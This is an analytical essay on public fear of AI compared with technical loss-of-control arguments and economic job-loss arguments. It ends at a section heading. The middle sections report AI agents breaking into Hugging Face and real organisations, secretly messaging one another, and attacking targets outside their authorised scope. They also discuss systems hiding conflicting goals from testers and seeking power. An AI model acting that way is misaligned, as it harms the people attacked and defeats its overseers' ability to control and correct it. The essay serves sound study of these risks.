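Luccioni and LaCroix trace the term "artificial intelligence" to the 1950s, when researchers used it partly to attract funding for a summer workshop. It now covers both a small program that looks for tumours in scans and the large language models behind chatbots.

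Their best example of the confusion this causes is about the climate. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told an interviewer that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". But the programs that help most with climate modelling and materials science are mostly small ones that make predictions. Language models, which are driving the construction of data centres, need vastly more energy. Huang can defend language models by pointing to the smaller programs only because people call both AI.

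This is a good reason to ask which system somebody means, but it doesn't make every claim about AI too vague to assess. The word "drugs" covers both aspirin and fentanyl, yet anyone can understand a warning that fentanyl kills people. Hubinger was similarly specific, because he was warning about a superintelligence, not current models.

The conclusion about laws also goes too far. Governments do define AI differently. South Korea's definition is based on the imitation of human thought, and the European Union's is based on autonomy. A Canadian bill failed after legal scholars pointed out that it didn't define the "high impact systems" it was meant to govern. But a general law can contain specific rules. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content, and Luccioni and LaCroix propose this kind of marking themselves.

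### Out of proportion to what?

Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that "far exceeds objective harms". With ordinary crime, one can sometimes check whether the outrage is excessive. Garland discusses the alarm in Britain in 2007 after several shootings in London, when police figures showed that murders and gun crime were falling. Nobody can check a warning about extinction this way. If critics compare the alarm only with the harm AI has done so far, every warning about a new kind of harm counts as a panic.

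*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives an example of such a warning. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1985 he predicted that the seals in the boosters could fail and kill people. On the night before the launch in January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The seals had killed nobody until then, so his warning would have looked like panic if judged only by the harm so far.

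Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests this as a very crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) conclude in *Are the robots taking over?* that the threat from AI is low, but the estimates they report are far above that limit. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0.38 per cent, and AI experts put it at 3 per cent. If airliners crashed at the superforecasters' rate, about 380 of each day's 100,000 flights would crash.

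One objection is that such a rule would let anybody stop anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that this may be a problem when the probabilities are tiny, but the ones people claim for AI aren't. Critics can also fairly object that the estimates are guesses. Price accepts that they are rough, and that Boisjoly's team had a closer connection to the danger because they had worked on the rocket itself. But he notes that the shuttle figures were uncertain too. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100.

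Price's rule is a good guide for a government deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't show how frightened anybody should be, since people can check for dangers calmly. Some fears of AI may well be exaggerated. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a study that found this about fears of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. That study is their only evidence of exaggeration, and by their own argument, findings about one kind of AI may not apply to another. They call superintelligence speculative but don't estimate how likely it is.

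### Fear as advertising

Companies can profit from outrage. Garland describes how record producers tried to provoke a panic about ecstasy at Acid House raves to get free publicity. According to Luccioni and LaCroix, an AI company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. It can then ask for money, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that it can build the product before China does. It can also support expensive licensing rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. Appedu and Qin (2025) make a similar case in *Discourses of fear around AI*, citing Elon Musk, who warned against summoning an AI "demon" and later invested billions of dollars in building AI.

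Some warnings probably do work this way. But many of the people who warn about AI don't own an AI company. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. Coxon resigned before he owned any of his shares.

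Luccioni and LaCroix say that the main people warning of catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the leading AI companies. In a footnote they list six alarming headlines to show how prominent the subject has become, but only two are about what a company or its chief executive said. The others come from opinion articles, a page of readers' letters and a report on researchers' warnings. Six headlines are a small sample, but they don't suggest that most of the warnings come from the companies.

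Industry leaders also disagree with one another. Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, said that existing problems deserved people's full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. The New York Times headlined the interview with Huang "Jensen Huang Thinks A.I. Alarmism Has Gone Too Far". Both men's companies stood to gain if the public stayed calm.

A defender of the argument could reply that motives don't matter, because Hubinger's warning may make Anthropic look like the maker of something extraordinary even if he is sincere. But this version needs evidence that warnings bring in money, and Luccioni and LaCroix offer none. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains this more simply than the warnings do. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute,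 which campaigns about extinction, so he isn't neutral. But the timing supports them, since ChatGPT came out before the 2023 statement.

A warning is harder to see as marketing when it hurts the company's business. A company that postpones a model because it is dangerous loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up. It may still benefit overall if investors conclude that the model must be remarkable. So a short delay is weak evidence of sincerity, though the evidence gets stronger the longer the delay lasts.

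Different regulations would burden different companies. A licensing fee hurts a start-up more than a large company, but a limit on training the largest models mostly hurts the companies that train them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from large models, one of his concerns was that it could burden the state's AI companies. Frightening the public is also risky for an AI company, since most Americans already think slowing down AI development would be good.

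Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. OpenAI may have done so too. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that the company's agreements with its staff stopped them from warning the authorities about safety risks. A company that wanted to maximise alarm would have no reason to prevent such warnings.

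A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, just as a fear can be true even if it comes from a film. It makes sense to discount what Musk and the heads of AI companies say about danger, and then look at what people without shares in those companies say.

### Does doom distract?

A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell have made similar complaints. The claim that talk of future doom distracts from present risks is the easiest part of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument to test.

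Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments to test whether headlines about AI causing extinction make people less worried about AI's present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and another 4,800 Americans for the third, all from a website where people volunteer for online studies. They found no consistent sign that the headlines had this effect.

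Only one result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, readers thought such harms would matter somewhat less, but they also rated the harms as more likely, by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Neither difference appeared again in the third experiment, so both were probably due to chance.

The experiments can't fully settle whether discussion of long-term risks distracts from present ones, because participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked. Distraction is more likely when people have to choose, as when a parliamentary committee has one afternoon for hearings or a foundation has a fixed budget. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the harms and to sign a petition, which is closer to a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term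 risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

People on both sides of the argument have responded. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the result but objects to Hoes's use of the phrase "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who think that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms hard to see.

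The evidence about governments is mixed but doesn't suggest much distraction. Swoboda and colleagues note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while he vetoed the one on catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix describe New York, San Francisco and Thailand halting data centre construction in 2026, when warnings of extinction were more prominent than ever. Perhaps governments would have done more without those warnings. Finding out would require comparing how much legislative time and funding each kind of harm received before and after 2023.

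Luccioni and LaCroix have a stronger case as advice to campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction hasn't led to lasting public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about harms that could affect their own lives, such as losing a job or damage to their mental health. But if talk of extinction has so little effect, it is also less likely to be crowding out people's other concerns.

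### What Luccioni and LaCroix would do instead

Luccioni and LaCroix want researchers and journalists to name the exact system they are discussing, and governments to teach the public how the different kinds work. They want workers and communities to have a say in how companies develop AI. They think courts should apply existing laws on negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright. Families are already suing OpenAI on such grounds, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicides. Luccioni and LaCroix want new laws to deal with specific problems, as Colorado's does with discrimination by hiring software. They also want companies to disclose how much energy and human labour their models use, and to mark what the models produce. They complain that OpenAI and Anthropic let only approved researchers and organisations check text for these marks, which leaves out most teachers.

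Most of these proposals would be sensible even without a panic, and naming the system would probably also help worried people. Luccioni and LaCroix also hope that better education will calm the public. They cite early studies in which people who knew more about AI were less anxious about it, but admit that little research has been done on this.

The proposals do much less about loss of control. Luccioni and LaCroix want the law to treat the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an ordinary failure of corporate security. That is reasonable, but they write in a footnote that the agents "accessed the Internet in order to examine datasets", which leaves out what was alarming about the incident. Negligence law can make companies more careful by making them pay for the damage they do, but a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to sue.

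One of their examples supports the other side. They praise the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while the science was still developing, and set up panels to review the evidence. People who worry about superintelligence are asking for much the same willingness to act before the science is certain.

### Hysteria or feedback

According to Garland, calling a public reaction "merely a moral panic" has become a standard move in arguments about social problems. The label is useful against real exaggeration, but it also lets a speaker dismiss an objection without answering it.

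Hilliard and her colleagues describe "mass hysteria around robot-induced doomsday". Their evidence is that almost 34,000 people signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the most advanced model at the time. They blame films like *I, Robot* and the public's lack of education about AI. But they offer no evidence about why people signed, and a temporary pause is a fairly moderate request. They also accept part of what the signatories feared, since they describe AI with the wrong goals as the first step towards "humanity's loss of agency".

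Two of the three people who wrote the paper work at the company Holistic AI, and the paper aims to help the public embrace AI with more confidence. Anyone who discounts warnings because the speaker may profit from them should discount this reassurance for the same reason. Price sensibly suggests that decision-makers should ignore attacks on the character and motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice. By that standard, it is fair to raise Musk's investments but not to dismiss a warning as "hysteria".

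Luccioni and LaCroix are more sympathetic to the public. They describe resistance to data centres as a direct response to real problems, such as strained power grids and water shortages, but elsewhere they say the same protests feed the companies' hype. A woman who protests because a data centre is using up her town's water isn't panicking, even if her placard shows a killer robot. Appedu and Qin also think that fear serves the industry, but they add that it can be a reasonable response, especially for people whom technology has already harmed.

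Inna Tokarev Sela, who runs a company called illumex, asks readers of her World Economic Forum article *Why public uncertainty is a defining challenge of the AI era* to treat anxiety about AI as "a vital feedback mechanism" and not dismiss it as "just fear of technology". She thinks people feel left out and distrust the institutions behind AI as well as the technology. She recommends systems people can understand, public participation in decisions, and rules people can see working.

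This is kinder than talk of hysteria, and more useful, because it gives companies something to fix. But Tokarev Sela also worries that anxious people will stop using AI, and all her remedies assume that AI will keep spreading. The woman with the placard would get a clearer explanation and an invitation to a meeting, though Tokarev Sela doesn't say whether the meeting could decide against the data centre.

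## How the fear differs from the technical arguments about loss of control

People can fear losing control of AI without knowing how it would happen, but researchers who argue that it could happen have to explain how, in steps that others can check and dispute.

The technical argument for loss of control is much older than the phrase "AI anxiety". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control. Turing died in 1954, before there were any AI companies, so his prediction wasn't marketing for them. The post also quotes Stuart Russell, who argues that AI will probably succeed, and that unconstrained success brings huge risks as well as huge benefits, so people should work out now how to avoid the risks. This is sensible, but it doesn't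 explain why success would be risky.

### From goals to loss of control

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a much fuller version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. His paper starts with systems that pursue goals. A woman who wants to go to New York buys a plane ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. AI agents pursue goals in the same loose sense. Companies have good reason to build them because customers will pay more for a program that arranges the whole trip than for one that lists flights.

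The agent's goals may differ from the ones its makers intended, a problem that researchers call misalignment. Developers train a modern system instead of writing its goals into it. They adjust it until its behaviour scores well on something they can measure, but they can't tell from a good score what the system is aiming at. Even a written goal can go wrong. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, repeats an example in which an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

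According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so he thinks nobody should count on a machine clever enough to do this being wise enough not to. Brundage imagines an agent as intelligent as Einstein that only wants to count blades of grass, which would be odd but not contradictory. Carlsmith imagines a program built to lose at chess, which wouldn't start trying to win as it got cleverer. The thesis shows only that great intelligence and bad goals can go together, and they might still rarely do so in practice.

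Most mistaken goals wouldn't threaten humanity. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its goals, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do a lot of harm, but the harm would stop once engineers fixed the fault. The system would be far more dangerous if it tried to keep the engineers out, or broke into other computers to help it plan.

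The argument therefore needs a reason to expect such behaviour. Bostrom's reason is that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, if nobody changes that goal, and if it has more money, computing power and technology. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence", and the chess robot that locks the workshop door shows that it doesn't require free will. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space. The AIs earned rewards only for hiding or finding, but learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith points out that the space was very simple and that the trainers weren't trying to discourage the behaviour.

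Attempts to correct a capable AI system may fail if its goals conflict with its makers', because it would have a reason to hide the conflict during tests and behave well until it could act freely. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent and turns the Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and the means of making more. The example shows that a machine could destroy humanity without hating anyone, and that a harmless-sounding goal can be disastrous if it has no stopping point. Bostrom isn't forecasting that anyone will build such a machine, and he doesn't claim that real systems will have one simple goal or that the outcome has any particular probability. The example also assumes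 that the machine could become so powerful before anybody stopped it, which many critics dispute.

Philosophers have questioned the claim that an AI system with a bad goal would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to the mathematical theorems that some researchers use to support this claim. A simpler objection is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Most people could do more of what they want with a billion dollars, but few set out to become billionaires, because it would take years and probably fail. This is a good reason to doubt that every system with a bad goal would seek power, but it is less reassuring about a system that could get power easily.

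Carlsmith treats the step as an empirical claim that could be false. Perhaps training will produce systems that never consider grabbing power, much as most people never consider murder when they make plans. He says it would be "great news" if this were easy to achieve. But the system would have to overlook a method it knew would work, and he suspects this is hard to arrange.

### Carlsmith's estimate

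Carlsmith gave each premise a probability. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to do the same, and *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their answers with his. Open Philanthropy, his employer, paid for the exercise. Each percentage in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
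|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build capable, planning systems at an affordable cost | 65 | 80 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 90 |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40 | 58 |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 25 |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40 | 5 |
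| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 40 |
| All six are true | about 5 | 1 |

The systems must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith based his 65 per cent estimate on his own forecast of AI progress. He thought the incentives to build such systems would probably be strong because many useful tasks seem to need planning. He left 20 per cent for the possibility that collections of narrower programs could do the same work.

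He was least sure how hard it would be to build systems that don't seek power. Training heavily against any sign of such behaviour might prevent much of it, and tests might catch most of the failures. Companies might also decline to use unsafe AI, just as people would mostly stop flying if engineers couldn't build safe planes. But a system might deceive its testers, or a company might risk using an unsafe one because a competitor was about to.

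The trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first and thought people might respond to them in time. He also thought that even a disaster on this scale was far from certain to lead to permanent disempowerment, since the world might finally act. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which includes both extinction and survival under machines that nobody could remove. His remaining 5 per cent allows for disempowerment that would not be a catastrophe, for example if the machines went on to create a good future.

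Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5 per cent. If Carlsmith had put the probability that safe systems will be hard to build at 80 per cent instead of 40, the result would have doubled to about 10 per cent. One doubtful estimate can therefore affect the result as much as all the evidence about the other five.

The first four figures multiply to 13.5 per cent, Carlsmith's estimate for a trillion-dollar disaster, which is close to the roughly 10 per cent that the superforecasters' figures imply. But Carlsmith puts the chance that humanity would then permanently lose power at 40 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' 5 per cent. The superforecasters also doubt that losing power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that mostly an ethical question and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

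In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of his judgements changed. In 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate isn't tied to 2070, so readers can't use it to tell how much his original estimate has changed since 2022.

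### What is wrong with multiplying

The arithmetic is sound if each figure is conditional on the earlier ones, but critics doubt that people can produce such figures. It is hard to imagine a world in which powerful systems exist and safe ones are very difficult to build, and then judge whether a disaster would follow in that world. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who splits a prediction into ten steps and never goes above 80 per cent will end up at 11 per cent or less, whatever the subject. Critics call this the "multiple stage fallacy".

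Nate Soares, whose talk at Harvard alarmed some of the newcomers in his audience, reviewed Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used a shorter, three-premise version of the argument that Carlsmith had also provided. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent, and thought even this was probably too low.

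The fallacy explains little of that gap, because both men used the same three premises. Soares thinks that a sufficiently capable system could quickly invent technology that would let it overpower everyone. Carlsmith replied that it is harder to describe how a sudden takeover would happen without advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking. Anyone choosing between 5 and 77 per cent would do better to study whether a system could quickly gain such powers than to average the two figures.

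The superforecasters' answers are better evidence that the method matters. Their figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 per cent, but their overall estimate was 1 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the medians for separate questions needn't multiply to the median for all of them together. But the difference is also what one would expect if splitting up a prediction lowers the estimate.

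A catastrophe could also happen when some of the premises are false. For example, a dangerous system might escape from a laboratory without anybody deciding to use it. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his total is a lower bound and says he would raise it by a point or two. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland argues that dividing the risk into separate premises makes estimates too low, and he prefers to estimate how likely things are to go well. Carlsmith replied that this would bring in too much else, including people misusing AI that works as intended.

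Carlsmith acknowledged that his figure was rough. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also admitted that most of the people he discusses AI with worry about it, which could bias him in ways that are hard to correct.

### Evidence from 2026

Carlsmith gives breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and secretly coordinating with other AI systems as examples of what unintended power-seeking might look like. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), which restates his premises as narrower claims, found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' intentions. By 2026, AI agents had done all three of the things Carlsmith described.

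In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed later in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

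Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The British government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, before release and with some safeguards off. According to The Next Web, that model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model.

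These findings support some premises much more than others. They leave little doubt that companies have strong incentives to build agents that plan. They support the claim that a system will pursue things nobody asked for when doing so helps with its task, even if the task is only to score well. They show that training hasn't reliably prevented this so far, and the comparison between the two models gives some reason to think that greater ability doesn't solve the problem. But this was one comparison in a simulation, using models with fewer safeguards than the public versions.

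There is much less evidence about the later premises. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, and nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that the agents wanted lasting power or would have fought to keep it. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model supports Carlsmith's more hopeful thought that tests will reveal problems and companies will hold back. The response to the break-in is less encouraging. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The week's delay did limited harm, but a similar delay with a more capable system could matter a great deal.

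### What experts estimate

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Most respondents were probably giving a rough impression rather than a calculated estimate.

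The lower figures that Hilliard reports for AI experts and superforecasters come from a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked about extinction by 2100, so they exclude outcomes in which people survive but no longer hold power. The organisers wanted participants to debate their estimates, but one participant commented under Carlsmith's article on the superforecasters that their group barely argued.

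Prominent people have given higher figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent and that Musk has gone as high as 20. Many people took Hubinger's estimate as a blunder or marketing, but Axios points out that influential people in AI had been saying something similar for years. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, though, so it is much more alarming than the same figure for a century would be.

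These estimates are rough and differ by a factor of ten or more, but they show that many informed people think the danger is worth taking seriously.

### The fear beside the argument

The public fear and the technical argument often concern different events. Carlsmith writes about a particular kind of failure in systems with particular abilities. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could get out of control may be thinking of that failure, of a film, or of a benefits office where nobody can explain the computer's decision.

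The technical argument has stated premises, so people who disagree about it can find out which ones they dispute. Carlsmith and the superforecasters, for example, could see that they differ mostly over whether a disaster would become permanent. A frightened woman and her calm husband can't tell where they disagree by comparing their feelings. They would have to ask each other what they expect to happen, and they might find that they expect the same thing.

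The fear and the technical argument change for different reasons. Sleeping well can ease the fear but has no effect on the argument. The argument would be weaker if there were a reliable way to find out what a system is aiming at, or if agents became more capable over several years while straying less often. A serious incident that people struggled to contain would strengthen it. According to Brundage, Yoshua Bengio thought in 2015 that complexity might keep AI from far surpassing people. Later progress could weaken that objection, and in 2023 Bengio signed the statement on extinction. Evidence sometimes changes the fear too, but many people remain afraid of flying after learning how rarely planes crash.

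The fear and the estimates of risk both vary in degree, but on different scales. A student might rate his fear at 6 out of 7 and Carlsmith might put the risk at 5 per cent, and neither figure can be converted into the other. In practice the two can affect each other. Carlsmith writes that his central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He could at least notice this, because his premises stayed the same while his estimate changed.

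The argument can also be used to decide where to act. Legal liability would weaken the incentive to use risky systems, research could make safe ones easier to build, and rehearsed shutdown plans could keep a disaster from becoming permanent. Halving any one of Carlsmith's probabilities halves his overall estimate, so a government that can't influence one of them can work on another. His report doesn't discuss which measures would be best, though in 2025 he supported international limits on developing superintelligence until people understand how to do it safely. Anxiety may lead someone to look into these questions or to stop reading the news, but it doesn't favour any particular policy.

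### Turning a fear into a claim

To turn "I'm scared AI will take over" into a claim that others can check, a person has to say which systems they mean, what would count as taking over, by when, and how likely they think it is. They might say, "There is at least a one in twenty chance that by 2070, AI systems will have taken power from nearly everyone, against their makers' intentions, and that nobody will be able to take it back."

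That claim is clear, but by the time anyone could confirm it, it would be too late to help. So he also needs claims he can check sooner. He could predict that each new generation of agents will leave its authorised scope more often in independent tests than the last, or that within five years a company will release a model after its own tests have found such behaviour. If neither happens, he should lower his estimate, though perhaps not to zero. He may also find that he was worried all along about how much power a few companies already have, rather than about machines seizing power. That is a reasonable worry too, but evidence about misaligned agents would neither confirm nor relieve it.

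People can be right to be afraid even if they can't give an argument for their fear. A passenger who feels uneasy on an overcrowded ferry may be in real danger even if she knows nothing about buoyancy. Her unease is some evidence of danger if she has often travelled by ferry and this trip feels different. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence, so dread or calm about it that is not backed by an argument is weaker evidence.

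A sound argument about the risk doesn't settle how anyone should feel. If Carlsmith's 5 per cent is right, then on Fritz's account some anxiety fits the situation, but it doesn't follow that people ought to feel as much as they can bear. A reader who accepts the estimate has a strong reason to want better tests and stricter limits, but may still feel less nervous about AI than about a dental appointment.

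## How the fear differs from the economic arguments about jobs

Someone who fears losing a job to AI usually pictures the whole job disappearing. Economists who study AI and work break that outcome into steps that people can dispute. They start with the tasks that make up the job, because AI rarely takes over all of them at once.

### From tasks to jobs

Besides translating, a translator finds clients, asks authors what they meant and answers for mistakes. To estimate how exposed a job like this is to AI, researchers list its tasks and judge how many AI could do or speed up. One common measure relies on ratings by GPT-4. Another, from Anthropic, counts how often people ask Claude for help with each task. An exposure of 60 per cent means that AI could do or speed up 60 per cent of a job's tasks, not that the job has a 60 per cent chance of disappearing.

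AI can substitute for a translator, as when a client puts a leaflet through a chatbot instead of hiring her. It can also complement her by drafting the routine passages, which leaves her more time for the difficult ones and makes an hour of her work worth more. One tool can do both in the same office, for example by helping a senior lawyer with research she used to give to a trainee.

AI may also change pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research by the economists Autor and Thompson on jobs that lose only some of their tasks. If AI takes over the easy tasks, the job may employ fewer people at higher wages, because the remaining work requires more expertise. Wages may fall if AI takes over the expert tasks instead.

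AI can also create work by making something cheaper. If translation costs less, people will have more translated, and somebody has to do the parts that AI can't. Whether this makes up for the work AI takes away depends on how much more translation people buy.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 translators produce 100 manuals a month, and AI cuts the labour per manual by 40 per cent. If wages are the only cost and agencies compete hard, the price of a manual also falls by 40 per cent.

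The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is ε, multiplying the price by 0.6 multiplies sales by 0.6^(−ε). Each manual now needs 0.6 times as much labour, so employment is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε), or 0.6^(1−ε). The table shows the result for three elasticities. Its last column assumes that wages are only half the cost of a manual and that the other costs stay the same.

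| Elasticity | Manuals sold | Translators needed | Translators needed if wages are half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 77 | 67 |
| 1 | 167 | 100 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 215 | 129 | 84 |

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total amount whatever the price. All of it goes on wages, so it pays for as many translators as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 29 per cent more manuals but spend 23 per cent less, and 23 translators lose their work. If customers spend the money they saved on something else that people make for the same wages, such as restaurant meals, it pays for 23 jobs there. Total employment stays the same, but a translator who can't cook may not be able to take one of those jobs.

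Several of these assumptions fail in practice. Agencies also pay for offices and software, including the AI. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by only 20 per cent, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.3 to keep all 100 translators in work. If agencies face little competition, they may keep the savings as profit, in which case sales don't rise and 40 translators lose their jobs. The elasticity can also fall, because once people have translated everything they want to read, a lower price won't increase sales much. And the saving may be less than 40 per cent. Raymond and Dillon (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that programmers spend extra time reviewing and debugging AI-written code.

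The example also assumes that people do the extra work. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated job market in which AI workers cost 70 per cent of a human wage and compete with people for vacancies. Firms grew from 250 positions to 312, but by the end AI held about a third of the jobs, and 12 fewer people had work than in the same market without AI. Even when firing was too expensive for firms to dismiss anybody, human employment fell by five because AI filled some of the openings. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and aren't a forecast, but they show that firms can grow without employing more people.

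*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American data on 84 industries from 1978 to 1998 to explain why job losses show up before job creation, tracking existing firms and new ones separately. If many of the new jobs will be in firms that don't exist yet, early figures will look worse than later ones.

### The payroll records

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University. They studied records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. They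 report this as a decline of 19 per cent relative to the less exposed groups. By the same measure, the decline was 15 per cent in July 2025.

Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs didn't leave or lose them more often than before. Total employment of young workers fell by only about 2 per cent, and employment of all ages at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. The 19 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs.

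Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the pattern remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs.

Other details suggest caution. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and allowing for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may itself have hurt graduates, since it is good at what people learn from textbooks. That is possible, but the estimate would shrink in the same way if something else had hurt them. The most exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and began falling back before ChatGPT came out. And a large government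 survey shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their figures as early signs, not as an estimate of what AI has caused.

The pattern also appears beyond ADP's customers. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses official records that link workers to employers. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because firms hired fewer of them.

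### Remote work

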